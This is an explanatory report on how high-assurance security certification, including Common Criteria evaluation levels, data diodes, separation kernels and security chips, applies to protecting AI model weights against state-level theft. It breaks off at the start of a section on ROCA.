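# High-Assurance Security Certification and Its Fit to AI Infrastructure

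## What a security certificate claims, and what protecting model weights demands

In high-assurance security certification, governments examine a product in depth before they trust it with important secrets. A laboratory or an agency studies the design of a product, such as an encryption device or the core of an operating system, and tests whether it works as its maker claims. An official body then issues a certificate or adds the product to an approved list. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have bought equipment this way for decades. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now have reason to consider it too, because their data centres hold files that a foreign intelligence service might work hard to copy.

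### Why a state would steal model weights

A trained AI model consists of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, focuses on the weights because they embody nearly everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the data and the improvements in training methods. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs and can run the model without the owner's usage limits or monitoring. The thief would still need computers, at an estimated cost in 2024 of under half a cent per roughly 750 words, and knowledge of the model's architecture, which might be inferred from the weights.

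Weights are also easier to guard than some other secrets, such as a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize. The weights of a large model fill terabytes, and most people who work with a model never need to read the raw numbers.

States have a motive for stealing model weights beyond saving money. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on a laboratory that is close to automating AI research. Such a laboratory would earn less of its return from selling access to a model and more from using the model to build better ones. A rival state that copied the weights could use them the same way, and one that failed to copy them might try sabotage.

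### Security Level 5 and its attacker

RAND sorted defences into five levels according to the attacker that each should stop.

| Level | Attacks that the system should thwart |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts and untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professional hackers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, which can mount more than 100 a year |
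| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which run only a handful |

RAND describes a system at any of the first four security levels as one that can "likely" thwart its attackers, but for Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest, it requires only that someone could plausibly claim this.

In the 2026 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on the task with a budget of up to $1 billion. The operation also draws on infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades. The budget alone understates the threat because, as RAND pointed out, a state that already has a stock of undisclosed software flaws and spying tools pays far less for one more operation than an outsider starting from nothing. National security experts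 also told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of from such states had never become public, so the absence of publicly known attacks is weak evidence of safety.

In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, wants AI laboratories to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029. Neither RAND's report nor the draft standard includes a test that a site can pass. RAND described its lists of measures as guidance, not a compliance regime. The experts it consulted disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The draft standard, at version 0.1, covers only the measures that take years to prepare. A laboratory that claimed to have reached SL5 would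 therefore still have to justify the claim.

### Function and assurance

A security function is what a product does to protect something, such as encrypting traffic or refusing a forged password. Assurance is the grounds for believing that the function works as claimed. Two encryption devices may use the same algorithm and have identical data sheets, but if outsiders have examined the design, source code and test records of only one, that device has much higher assurance. The difference matters most against an attacker who can spend years looking for a mistake in the implementation.

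The Common Criteria (2022), also known as ISO/IEC 15408, is the main international standard for such examinations. It reflects this distinction by keeping separate catalogues of functional requirements, which describe what a product must do, and assurance requirements, which describe what the developer must document and what the examiners must check. The Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, grade only the thoroughness of the examination, so a product at a high level may offer very little protection, even if the protection it does offer is very reliable.

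Someone who relies on a protective measure has to defend two beliefs about it: that it is sufficient, meaning it would counter the threat if it worked as claimed, and that it is correct, meaning it does work as claimed. A well-made lock on the wrong door is correct but not sufficient. Most buyers lack the skill or money to check either belief themselves and would rather not take the seller's word for it, so they turn to an independent evaluation.

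### Who does what in an evaluation

The vendor first writes a Security Target, which states the claims against which examiners will judge the product. It lists the threats and security functions and defines the target of evaluation, the exact part, version and configuration under examination. The target of evaluation can be a whole product, several products or a single component. Where governments buy many products of one kind, such as firewalls, they can publish a Protection Profile, a standard set of requirements for that category. The American scheme now requires "exact conformance", which means the vendor's claims must match the profile with nothing missing or added.

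An accredited laboratory, chosen and paid by the vendor, then examines the product. Patel (2026) describes this work in *SoK*, a survey of how evaluations go wrong, drawing on the experience of a former evaluator. The evaluators unpack the product and follow the vendor's manuals to configure it as the Security Target specifies. They run the required tests, many of which involve attempting a forbidden action and confirming that the product blocks it. They also look for vulnerabilities and record the evidence for every verdict in a confidential technical report.

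Finally, a national scheme reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. In the United States, this scheme is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). According to its director, Rolf (2025), in *US NIAP Overview*, the laboratory analyses, tests, documents and reports, while the scheme oversees, reviews and validates. The scheme publishes the Security Target and a summary report. More than thirty countries recognise one another's certificates under a common arrangement.

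According to Patel, an evaluation usually costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes months to years. In return, as NIAP (2023) tells government buyers, an agency can buy a commercial product without paying for its own tests or waiting for their results.

### How narrow the claim is

A certificate means only that evaluators examined one version of a product, in one configuration, against the claims in its own Security Target, and that a national scheme reviewed their work.

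Suppose a company makes a router, the R40, and wants to sell it to a defence ministry. The Security Target covers the R40 with firmware 3.1. In it, the company claims that administrators can connect only over encrypted sessions, that the router rejects invalid digital certificates from other machines, and that it keeps a log. The evaluation boundary excludes the traffic-analysis feature, which is why most customers buy the R40, and password checking, which a separate directory server handles. The evaluators follow the setup guide, which includes switching off two old protocols. They present the router with deliberately invalid certificates, confirm that it rejects them for the right reason, and pass the router.

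The ministry now has good evidence about three functions, but none about the traffic-analysis feature or the directory server. The directory server is outside the evaluation boundary, and under the Common Criteria, evaluators assume without testing that everything outside the boundary works correctly. The standard's examples of such assumptions include a requirement that administrators do not behave maliciously, which is a large assumption at a site whose adversary may bribe or blackmail the staff. If an administrator at the ministry switches an old protocol back on to support an ageing machine, the router is no longer in the configuration that the evaluators tested, and no alarm alerts anyone to the change.

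Six weeks after certification, a researcher finds a serious flaw in the R40's encryption library, and the company releases firmware 3.1.1 to fix it. The certificate covers only 3.1, so the ministry can either install the patch and run an uncertified router or keep the certified version with its known flaw. This example is invented, but the dilemma is common. Patel describes whole fleets of certified equipment in this position, and the Common Criteria Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* confirms that a certificate for version 1.0 does not cover even version 1.0.1. Vendors can apply to extend a certificate to a changed version, a procedure called assurance continuity. The standard also allows a vendor to respond to a newly found flaw by rewriting the Security Target to exclude it, which leaves the flaw in the router.

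Real certificates are just as specific. NIAP's *Juniper Networks ACX7024 and ACX7024X routers with Junos OS Evolved Version 24.4R2* (2026) identifies the two router models and the software release in its title. Its opening summary says that the report is not a US government endorsement and carries no warranty.

Each evaluation also assumes attackers only up to a chosen strength. Evaluators rate the effort needed to exploit a weakness, in expertise, resources and time, as its "attack potential". If exploiting a weakness would take a stronger attacker than the evaluation assumes, the Common Criteria class it as a residual vulnerability, and the product can pass with the weakness still in place. Patel reports that in evaluations against American Protection Profiles, the evaluators search public sources for known flaws, test the ones that might apply, and assume an attacker with limited time,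 standard equipment and public knowledge. The SL5 attacker has years, specialised equipment and unpublished knowledge. Evaluations at higher assurance levels assume stronger attackers, so readers of any certificate offered as protection for model weights need to check which attacker its evaluators assumed.

### Approving a product and authorizing a system

Even a certificate with a broad scope does not establish that a particular site is safe to run. That is a separate decision, which the Common Criteria call accreditation and US agencies call an authorization to operate. An official assesses the whole system in its actual setting, including the guards, staff and procedures, and accepts or refuses the remaining risk. Product certificates are one input to that decision. The standard advises owners to check, before relying on a certificate, that the threats in the Security Target match those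 they face, that the site meets the conditions the evaluators assumed, and that the installers followed the guidance. If any of these checks fails, the owner cannot count on the assurance.

Protecting model weights requires securing a whole system, which takes far more than certifying the products in it. RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, including exploiting software flaws, bribery, extortion, tampering with suppliers and armed break-ins, and a certified router helps against a few of them. RAND also warned that extra strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another.

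Certifying each component also does not certify the system they form. The Common Criteria describe three ways of combining components: one can run on top of another, as software runs on a smart card's chip; two can communicate over a network; or one can be part of a larger product. The standard provides techniques for carrying assurance across only the first, layered arrangement. An AI cluster uses all three, with thousands of machines exchanging data over fast networks, so even a site built entirely from certified parts would still need someone to examine how they behave together.

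It is not settled who should judge whether a facility is fit to hold model weights. The draft SL5 standard takes its building rules from the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Thiergart and colleagues replace the official who accredits such a room with the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, so the person judging the facility would work for the company that wants to use the weights.

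### The trusted computing base

How much an examiner must inspect depends on the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. A fault in any part of it can break the claim, but faults elsewhere cannot. The nearest Common Criteria term, "TOE security functionality", covers only the parts within the target of evaluation (TOE). The trusted computing base includes everything the claim depends on, even if it is outside the boundary the vendor drew.

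If an ordinary program holds a server's secret key, the claim that the key never leaves the server depends on that program, the operating system and its drivers, the firmware that starts the machine, and the processor. Together these involve millions of lines of code from many suppliers. A separate chip can hold the key and perform the same function while accepting only a few commands, none of which can export the key. The claim then depends only on the chip, and a small team could plausibly read all the relevant code. An attacker who takes over the rest of the server may misuse the key while in control, but cannot extract it.

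Size causes problems beyond the added hours of reading. Components can fail in combination, and the number of combinations grows faster than the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Evaluators rarely examine these combinations. Patel observes that the prescribed tests check requirements one at a time, so they tend to miss faults that appear only when two features interact. A large base also contains more code that will eventually need a patch, and each patch raises the R40's problem again.

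For SL4 and above, RAND advises organisations to shrink the security-critical surface until people can review and test all of it, often by hand, and to expect some loss of convenience and productivity. This is difficult with AI hardware. Thiergart and colleagues note that on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, the chips that hold the weights while a model runs, memory isolation relies on a protected area of the server's main processor. Security claims about the accelerator therefore also depend on that processor, which is itself very complicated.

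Three questions matter for any certification regime that might protect model weights. What do the examiners examine, and how much of the trusted computing base does that leave out? How long does the examination take? What happens to the certificate when the product changes? The last two questions are related because, if an examination takes a year and the vendor replaces the software every few weeks, the certificate will cover a version that the site stopped running long ago.

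## The data diode: what an EAL7 evaluation demands

The depth of an evaluation depends on the Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) that the vendor chooses. The Common Criteria define seven levels, and each keeps or strengthens every requirement of the level below.

| Level | Main additions | Attack potential the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Tests against the product's own documentation | Basic |
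| EAL2 | A basic design description and the developer's test records | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller tests and controls on the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | A modular design and a look at part of the source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formal design descriptions and well-structured code | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A mathematical model of security rules and a simple, layered design | High |
| EAL7 | A formal specification and complete retesting | High |

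A laboratory should be able to complete an EAL1 evaluation without the developer's help. According to the Common Criteria, EAL4 is the highest level a company is likely to reach economically with an existing product line. Above that, the company generally has to plan for the evaluation when it designs the product, so a chip maker could not expect to submit the accelerator it already sells. Separation kernels and security chips have reached EAL6. The standard describes EAL7 as limited in practice to products with a narrow security function that suits extensive mathematical analysis.

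### What EAL6 requires and what EAL7 adds

The upper levels differ partly in how precise the developer's written descriptions must be. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the manual that evaluators follow, calls a description informal if it uses ordinary language with defined terms. A semi-formal description uses a restricted notation, such as a diagram in which every arrow has one fixed meaning. A formal description uses mathematical notation with rules of inference, so a reader or a computer can check whether a conclusion follows.

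At EAL6 the developer must produce a formal security policy model, which states selected security rules mathematically. One such rule is that no information passes from a secret network to a public one. Rules that the developer leaves out of the model get no mathematical treatment.

The developer also writes a semi-formal functional specification covering every interface through which someone could reach the security functions, including the error messages. A semi-formal modular design then describes the parts behind those interfaces. The developer hands over the source code, or the circuit drawings for hardware, and maps all of it to the design. At EAL4 the evaluators study only a subset of the code.

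EAL6 requires a product's internals to be "minimally complex", meaning modular, layered and simple. A vendor with a tangled code base could not meet this requirement with documentation alone and would have to rewrite the security functions before the evaluation could succeed.

Testing goes down to individual modules. The developer tests every security interface and accounts for the order of the tests, since a test may pass only because an earlier one left the product in a particular state. The evaluators repeat a sample of these tests and add some of their own.

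Evaluators also examine how and where the product is made, because an attacker who can alter it at the factory does not need to find a flaw. From EAL3 to EAL5, the developer only has to identify the security measures at its sites, but at EAL6 it has to show that they are sufficient. It also needs automated version control that covers its development tools, and coding standards for every part of the product.

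For the vulnerability analysis, the evaluators plan a structured search through all the design evidence. They might consider what malformed input could do at each external interface. They also search conference papers and university theses for known attacks. The methodology excludes weaknesses in the cryptographic algorithms themselves from this analysis.

Only five requirements change between EAL6 and EAL7.

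| Requirement | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional specification | Semi-formal | Semi-formal, plus a formal specification |
| Design | Semi-formal | Semi-formal, plus a formal version of the high-level design |
| Depth of the developer's tests | Each module | The code or circuit itself |
| Independent testing | Evaluators confirm a sample of the developer's results | Evaluators confirm all of them |
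| Development process | The developer defines it | The developer also measures it |

With a formal specification and a formal high-level design, the developer can prove mathematically that the two match. EAL7 therefore gives better grounds for believing the design is right, but the assumed attacker is no stronger than at EAL6. Evaluators also have less guidance at EAL7. The methodology has about six pages on checking an EAL6 functional specification and less than one on checking the EAL7 version.

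No level, not even EAL7, includes a procedure for fixing flaws discovered later. Vendors can add one, and a plus sign, as in "EAL7+", shows that a vendor has added something to the standard package.

### Scoring an attack

Evaluators decide whether a product resists "high attack potential" by estimating the effort each successful attack requires and converting it into points. They consider the time needed to find and exploit the weakness, as well as the attacker's expertise, inside knowledge of the product, access to it, and equipment.

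Suppose the evaluators find that an expert could extract the key from an encryption device. The attack takes three months and requires only public documents, less than a day's access to a few of the devices, and specialised equipment that infers secrets from a chip's power use. The table below scores this attack beside one that would need everything the SL5 attacker has: years of work, many kinds of expert, closely held design secrets, prolonged access and several purpose-built tools.

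| Factor | Three-month expert attack | Attack needing the SL5 attacker's full resources |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 (three months) | 19 (more than six months) |
| Expertise | 6 (one expert) | 8 (experts in several fields) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (known to a few individuals) |
| Access | 1 (easy) | 10 (difficult) |
| Equipment | 4 (specialised) | 9 (several purpose-built types) |
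| Total | 21 | 57 |

The methodology rates attacks of up to 9 points as basic, 10 to 13 as enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 as moderate, 20 to 24 as high, and 25 or more as "beyond high". The expert's attack scores 21 points, which is high, so the device would fail at EAL6 or EAL7. It could still pass at EAL5, where it has to resist only moderate attacks.

The SL5 attack gets the highest score the table allows. The scale cannot measure how far such an attacker exceeds the threshold, because seven months and seven years of work both earn 19 points, and two experts in different fields earn the same score as 1,000 experts.

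Even an attacker without a state's resources can mount an attack that falls outside the evaluation. If one expert works for more than six months with public information, unlimited access and ordinary equipment, the attack scores 25 points (19 for time and 6 for expertise), which is enough to exclude it. The product could still pass at EAL7 even if the evaluators knew that this attack would succeed.

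Keeping design details secret also adds points, which is a problem when the attacker has spies. For example, an attack might take an expert two weeks and require specialised equipment, access to the device throughout, and design details that only a handful of engineers know. It would score 2 for time, 6 for expertise, 11 for knowledge, 4 for access and 4 for equipment. The total of 27 is beyond high, so the product would pass. A state that has already bribed one of the engineers faces only the other 16 points of effort, which would count as moderate.

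The scores are also rough. According to the methodology itself, nobody has proved the point values mathematically, and several weaknesses together may make a product easier to attack than their separate scores suggest. Evaluators often estimate the effort instead of carrying out the whole attack. A pass at EAL6 or EAL7 is still useful against a state, because skilled evaluators have searched for the easy routes that a state would take if they existed. But it does not show that the product would withstand an operation on the scale SL5 assumes.

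### A one-way box with no software

The Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode shows what kind of product can meet the EAL7 requirements. A data diode physically restricts data to one direction. A ministry could use one to bring e-mail and software updates into a secret network while preventing any data from leaving through the same connection. The Dutch company Fox Crypto developed this diode, and the current certificate names the company as Sentyron.

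Data arrives through an optical fibre at the upstream port, where a photocell turns the light into an electrical signal. The signal crosses the box to a light source, which sends it into another fibre at the downstream port. The downstream port has no working path to send a signal back, so the sender has to use a protocol that does not wait for an acknowledgement.

*Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) draws the evaluation boundary around this single box. The box contains no software, firmware, programmable logic or memory, and its owner has no settings to change. The two certified versions differ only in speed. The only threat the Security Target lists is that someone on the downstream side sends data upstream, by accident or on purpose. Its entire security policy is that information may flow from upstream to downstream but not back.

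Fox had to supply a formal model of this policy, a formal specification, and a formal high-level design. A mathematical proof can show that the design permits no reverse flow, but it cannot rule out a stray electrical signal leaking through the finished circuit, so the evaluators had to check for that physically.

*Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10* (Van der Schoot, 2018) describes how the laboratory Riscure evaluated the diode. The design had two subsystems, one for power and one for data, and four interfaces, one of which was the indicator lights. Fox tested the design, every manufactured unit, and samples from each batch under abnormal conditions. Riscure's evaluators compared the components inside the box with the design documents and repeated some of Fox's tests. They then worked through known techniques for attacking smart cards and similar devices, identified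 one potential vulnerability worth testing, and found nothing they could exploit.

Riscure evaluated the diode again in 2023, after Fox updated the documentation and replaced some mechanical parts and some electronic parts that play no role in security. *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10* (Ton, 2023) reports that the evaluators spent all ten days of testing trying to disturb the device. They fed a signal into the downstream side and measured how much of it reached the power supply lines. They also audited the sites where Fox develops the diode and where it is made.

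Both certification reports give a pass for every EAL7 requirement. But both describe the evaluators repeating a selection of the developer's tests, while EAL7 requires them to confirm all the results, and neither report explains the discrepancy. It may matter little for a device this simple, but a buyer who relied on the EAL7 rating alone would not notice it.

The diode suits EAL7 because nearly every requirement is easier to meet for a simple product. The mathematical model has to cover only two ports and one rule. There is no code to read, so the evaluators can trace every path through the circuit. The box behaves the same way every time, so there are no configurations to compare, and an attacker on either network has nothing to reprogram. Fox will never need to issue a software patch for it. The only other EAL7 product in current marketing is also a data diode, made by Arbit, which describes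 it as one of only two products in the world listed at EAL7+.

### What the diode leaves to the site

Because the diode is simple, the site has to handle several security problems itself. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh assume that diodes, all pointing the same way, are the only connection between the two networks. A forgotten cable or a second, ordinary gateway would let data bypass the diode. They also assume that the site protects the diode to the standard of the network with the stricter rules.

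A less obvious assumption is that the site keeps the diode's power supply out of reach of the downstream network. The upstream port emits light whenever the diode has power, so someone downstream who could switch the power on and off could blink a message to a watcher upstream. Ton warns that the diode depends critically on its environment and on secure delivery, and that users must follow the installation manual meticulously.

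Another limit is that an evaluation may cover only leaks, as it did for an older diode made by Tenix. *Validation Report Tenix Datagate, Inc. Interactive Link Data Diode Device Version 2.1* (National Information Assurance Partnership, 2005) records the American scheme's certification that the device keeps data on the more secret network from leaking to the less secret one. The evaluators did not examine whether someone on the less secret network could corrupt data on the more secret one or disrupt its service. The diode does not inspect the data it passes inward, so malicious software can reach the more secret network. The evaluation also excluded the servers and software that prepare and receive the data, which the diode needs to do any useful work.

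For a site that holds model weights, a certified diode would therefore be good evidence about one network path in one direction. That evidence would not cover an employee who carries out a disk, or any separate channel that carries the model's answers out of the site.

### Time, money and expert labour

The Tenix evaluation shows how much work even a simple product can require. COACT, a commercial laboratory, checked the requirements up to EAL4 and some of the higher ones, ran all of the developer's tests, and attacked the tamper-resistant seals. The National Security Agency (NSA) did most of the design, testing and attack analysis above EAL4. No formal methodology existed for that part, so the NSA's evaluators worked directly from the text of the requirements. Two oversight panels reviewed the work, and one found discrepancies that had to be corrected. The list of documents Tenix supplied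 fills seven pages of the 21-page report, though some of the documents concerned a related keyboard switch.

Route Fifty's *'Guinea pigs' try top-level Common Criteria tests* (November 2003) reported that the American scheme had approved the start of the evaluation. The diode passed on 22 August 2005, at least 21 months later, while the wider product line was still being evaluated. COACT's test reports on that product line date from August 2004, about a year before the diode passed. Tenix had a head start because the product line already held the top rating under an older European scheme. But the evaluation may have taken longer than a later one would, because it was the first at EAL7 in the United States.

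The dates for Fox's diode suggest that experience shortens an evaluation only to a limited extent. Fox sent Riscure a version of the Security Target on 4 January 2023, and the evaluation ended on 19 September, so the work took at least eight months for a device without software that the same laboratory had already evaluated. It is unclear how much Riscure had to redo, because Ton's report contradicts itself on whether earlier results were reused. An earlier generation of the diode also took months to reach EAL7. Gedrojc (2010) claimed EAL4+ for it in *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target*. According to sec-certs, a database of security certificates, it received its first certificate on 7 September 2009, and the EAL7 version received one on 16 June 2010, nine months later.

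There are few other figures specific to EAL6 and EAL7, and even fewer for cost. The Fox and Tenix reports don't give a price. Patel's general figure of hundreds of thousands of dollars is a reasonable starting point, but it excludes the cost of designing a product simple enough to certify at these levels. An official at the US standards institute told Route Fifty that the resources required at the higher levels are "considerable". A data diode's design barely changes, so a wait of many months for its certificate is at least tolerable.

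### Recognition abroad

A vendor that has paid for an EAL7 evaluation cannot count on other governments to accept all of it. In 2003, the countries in the worldwide arrangement recognised one another's certificates up to EAL4. Since September 2014, they have recognised only certificates up to EAL2, which may include the optional procedures for fixing flaws, and certificates for products that exactly match an internationally agreed Protection Profile. A separate European agreement covers certificates up to EAL4, and higher for certain kinds of product.

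TrustCB's *Certificate Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10* (2025), valid until September 2028, applies these limits to the diode. The Dutch scheme certifies the diode at EAL7+, but the certificate is recognised only up to EAL4 in Europe and EAL2 worldwide. Governments elsewhere have not agreed to accept the rest of the Dutch evaluation, though they may choose to trust it. The full technical report, which would help them decide, is confidential. An AI company with data centres in several countries might therefore have to persuade each government separately that the extra assurance counts.

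## Separation kernels and security chips: what EAL6 has achieved and missed

Evaluators have certified separation kernels and security chips at or near EAL6. Unlike Fox's diode, both run software. A separation kernel is a very small operating-system core whose only function is to isolate programs on the same computer from each other. A security chip, like those in bank cards and passports, holds secret keys and uses them without releasing them. An AI data centre could use a kernel to stop other programs on a server from accessing the model weights, and a chip to hold the key that encrypts the weights in storage.

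### One kernel on one processor card

In September 2008 the American scheme certified INTEGRITY-178B, a separation kernel from Green Hills Software. Green Hills first sold it for aircraft, where a fault in one program must never delay or corrupt another. An engineer writes a fixed configuration file that divides the computer into partitions. The file sets each partition's memory, devices and processor time, and which partitions may communicate. The kernel enforces those rules and does little else. It has no file system, user logins or command line.

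A typical separation kernel has a few thousand lines of code. NIAP's *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008), the public report on the evaluation, gives no line count for this one. According to the report, the certificate covers one release of the kernel on one model of plug-in card with one model of processor, the PowerPC 750CXe. The card draws power from the host machine but does not otherwise depend on it for security. The evaluation boundary contains no device drivers. A customer can run a driver inside a partition, where the kernel confines it like any other program, but the evaluated configuration excludes drivers that share the kernel's privileges.

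People usually describe the product as EAL6+, but according to the same report it does not technically satisfy any EAL. The evaluators used the Separation Kernel Protection Profile, which the NSA issued in 2007. This profile replaces many of the standard assurance requirements with about 20 of its own, and the resulting set is called "High Robustness". NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011), for a later release on the same card, lists both labels. A buyer who compared this kernel with an EAL6 chip would therefore be comparing products that had passed different sets of checks.

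### What the mathematics covered

*Modeling and Security Analysis of a Commercial Real-Time Operating System Kernel* (Richards, 2010) describes a formal proof that treats the kernel as a machine that repeatedly turns one state, a large collection of stored values, into the next. The analysts replaced this machine with many copies of itself, each of which computes one value of the next state. A graph specifies which current values each copy receives. If the copies together always produce the same next state as the original machine, the graph must include every route by which one value can influence another.

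Suppose one partition holds an encryption key and another runs a chat program. If the copies that compute the chat program's memory receive nothing from the key's partition, and the results still match in every case, the key cannot affect the chat program in that step. A graph that gives every copy all the values would also satisfy the theorem, so the theorem alone does not establish this separation. Someone still has to compare the graph with the separation the customer wants.

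The analysts wrote their model in the language of ACL2, a program that checks proofs. The proof covers only the model, so reviewers had to judge by hand whether it matched the kernel's source code. To help them compare the two, the analysts made the model resemble the code almost line by line. Some proofs about the more detailed design levels were not machine-checked either. Another kernel, seL4, has had a proof about its source code since 2009.

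A second limit, which matters more for AI hardware, is that the mathematical analysis covered only the parts of the kernel that do not depend on a particular processor or board. The team wrote a methodical argument in ordinary language for the code that connects the kernel to the hardware. This division allowed Green Hills to reuse the proofs on other boards, but it left the code closest to the hardware with the weakest evidence.

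### Three years of evaluation

Green Hills had an automated test suite that exercised every instruction and every branch in the code. The laboratory, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), ran the whole suite, read its source code and added a few tests of its own, mostly of the configuration tools. SAIC finished in April 2008. A team at the NSA then installed the kernel and attacked it, partly with tools developed in-house, and concluded in August that it could resist an attacker with high attack potential. NIAP's report does not give the size of the NSA team or how long it spent on the attack, so outsiders cannot compare the team's effort with that of an SL5 attacker.

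The evaluation took at least three years. It was already under way when Green Hills Software (2005) announced it on 29 August 2005, and Route Fifty's *Integrity OS awarded first high-robustness evaluation* (2008) also dates the start of the source-code work to that year. Some of that time was needed because the evaluation was the first of its kind. The evaluators had to devise methods for requirements that had none, and the final version of the profile was not published until June 2007.

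*Formal Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2021) gives a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line of code to design, build, evaluate and certify a product at EAL6+. Heiser helped develop seL4, which he presents as cheaper, so he has an interest in the comparison. At $1,000 per line, a 4,000-line kernel would cost $4 million, and 10 million lines of drivers and firmware would cost $10 billion. The second figure is only an illustration, because no vendor could make that much code simple enough for EAL6.

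The evaluation also left customers with the difficult problem of covert channels, which are ways of sending information through something that wasn't designed for communication. For example, one program can vary how long it keeps the processor busy while another measures the delays. The kernel can eliminate most covert channels and slow down the rest, but this reduces performance. Customers who need a definite limit on the leakage must do further analysis with Green Hills' help, under a separate contract. The Security Target assumes that the programs on the kernel are trustworthy enough not to exploit the remaining channels. That assumption would be false on a server where an attacker controls one program and model weights sit in the next partition.

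### Why the NSA withdrew the profile

The certified card was a small embedded computer, but the US military also wanted to use the kernel on ordinary workstations. *One Box* (Staneszewski, 2008) describes a project at US Central Command to replace an analyst's separate Top Secret, Secret and unclassified computers with a single machine, on which INTEGRITY would keep the three systems apart. The hardware beneath the kernel included a processor, a memory controller, a graphics device, USB ports and other peripherals.

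According to Heiser, the project hoped to build on the existing certification by moving the kernel to this new hardware. In March 2010 the NSA concluded that such platforms were too complex to evaluate against the profile. The agency explained its reasoning in the paper *Separation Kernels on Commodity Workstations* and withdrew the profile in 2011. Its public notice of the decision, *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations*, cites difficulties with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity" on commodity platforms. The agency added that conforming to the profile did not by itself give enough confidence in the larger system around the kernel.

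The argument follows from how a kernel isolates programs. The kernel sets which areas of memory each program may use, and relies on the hardware to enforce those limits. On a workstation, a graphics or network device may be able to read memory directly, without going through the processor. Firmware that runs before the kernel, or in a more privileged mode, can change the settings on which the kernel depends. Programs that share the processor's cache may be able to learn about each other from small timing differences. All these parts belong to the workstation's trusted computing base, but the kernel's certificate covers none of them, and the manufacturer may replace them at any time.

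The NSA had seen some of these problems before the workstation project ended. In January 2009 it posted its *IA Guidance Executive Summary*, which summarizes advice on using evaluated kernels in embedded systems. The advice covers caches, direct memory access and the re-evaluation of components. It describes four ways of using such a kernel, and for one of them the NSA told engineers to redesign the system because no reasonable guidance would protect it well enough.

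Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) reports that the agency still called separation kernels a sound design choice and encouraged developers to consult the withdrawn profile. But the agency would no longer certify operating systems on their own, and would instead look at the evidence for a whole system in its context. Other countries continued to certify kernels. According to Heiser, the ProvenCore kernel reached EAL7 in 2019, and sec-certs records that Germany's security agency certified the L4Re kernel in 2025.

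A server full of AI accelerators is much more like the workstation than the PowerPC card, and it has many more devices that move data on their own. The NSA's decision is therefore the nearest precedent for protecting model weights by putting a certified kernel on an AI server, and it is a reason not to rely on the kernel's certificate alone.

### A certificate that stopped following the product

The scheme extended INTEGRITY-178B's certificate to new hardware at least once. In July 2009, eleven months after certification, it added a processor board for the Joint Strike Fighter, according to sec-certs' *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*. The later release received its own certificate in January 2011, and the original certificate expired in July 2012.

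A spokesman for SYSGO, a German competitor of Green Hills, told Aviation Today in 2020 that, as far as the company knew, nobody had maintained the certificates after the profile was withdrawn, so the certified versions still contained any flaws discovered since then. Green Hills' marketing director called this technically correct but irrelevant. He said that Green Hills updates the product for each customer and supplies evidence at the old standard, and that nobody had ever registered a public vulnerability against INTEGRITY-178.

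Both companies were promoting their own products. Green Hills' clean record is some evidence of quality, but weaker than it sounds, because few outsiders can obtain and study a specialised military and avionics kernel. Heiser's 2026 article *seL4* mentions critical vulnerabilities in the wider INTEGRITY product family but does not say whether they affected the certified version. Green Hills' updates may well be as good as the certified release, but only its customers and their government evaluators can check, and everyone else no longer has a public certificate to rely on.

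### Why security chips are easier to certify

EAL6 certificates are common for security chips. Such a chip has one processor, a small memory and a short list of commands, and its maker controls the hardware, the firmware and usually the cryptographic code. One company can therefore provide the evidence for nearly the entire trusted computing base. It may also sell the same design for years in very large numbers, which spreads out the cost of the evaluation.

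A small group of specialist laboratories, mostly in Europe, evaluates security chips. They own the equipment to open a chip, disturb it with a laser, and measure its power use or radio emissions while it handles a key. They discuss new attacks with chip makers and national agencies in closed working groups. The Protection Profile that many chip makers follow requires only EAL4, but adds the vulnerability analysis that belongs to EAL6 and EAL7. A chip marked "EAL4+" may therefore have been tested against the same assumed attacker as one marked "EAL6", though its design had to meet less demanding requirements.

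A chip needs software before it can serve as a passport or a bank card, and composite evaluation allows the software's developer to reuse the chip's certificate. The chip's laboratory writes a restricted report for later evaluators, summarising the attacks it tried and listing precautions that software must take, such as performing a sensitive check twice in case a laser disrupts the first one. When a company writes a passport application for the chip, its laboratory confirms that the application takes those precautions. It also attacks the finished combination, but does not repeat the whole analysis of the chip. Under European practice, the chip's attack tests should be no more than about 18 months old.

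This saves a lot of work and keeps the attack tests fairly recent. However, anything the first laboratory missed carries over to every certificate built on the chip.

### ROCA: weak keys from certified chips

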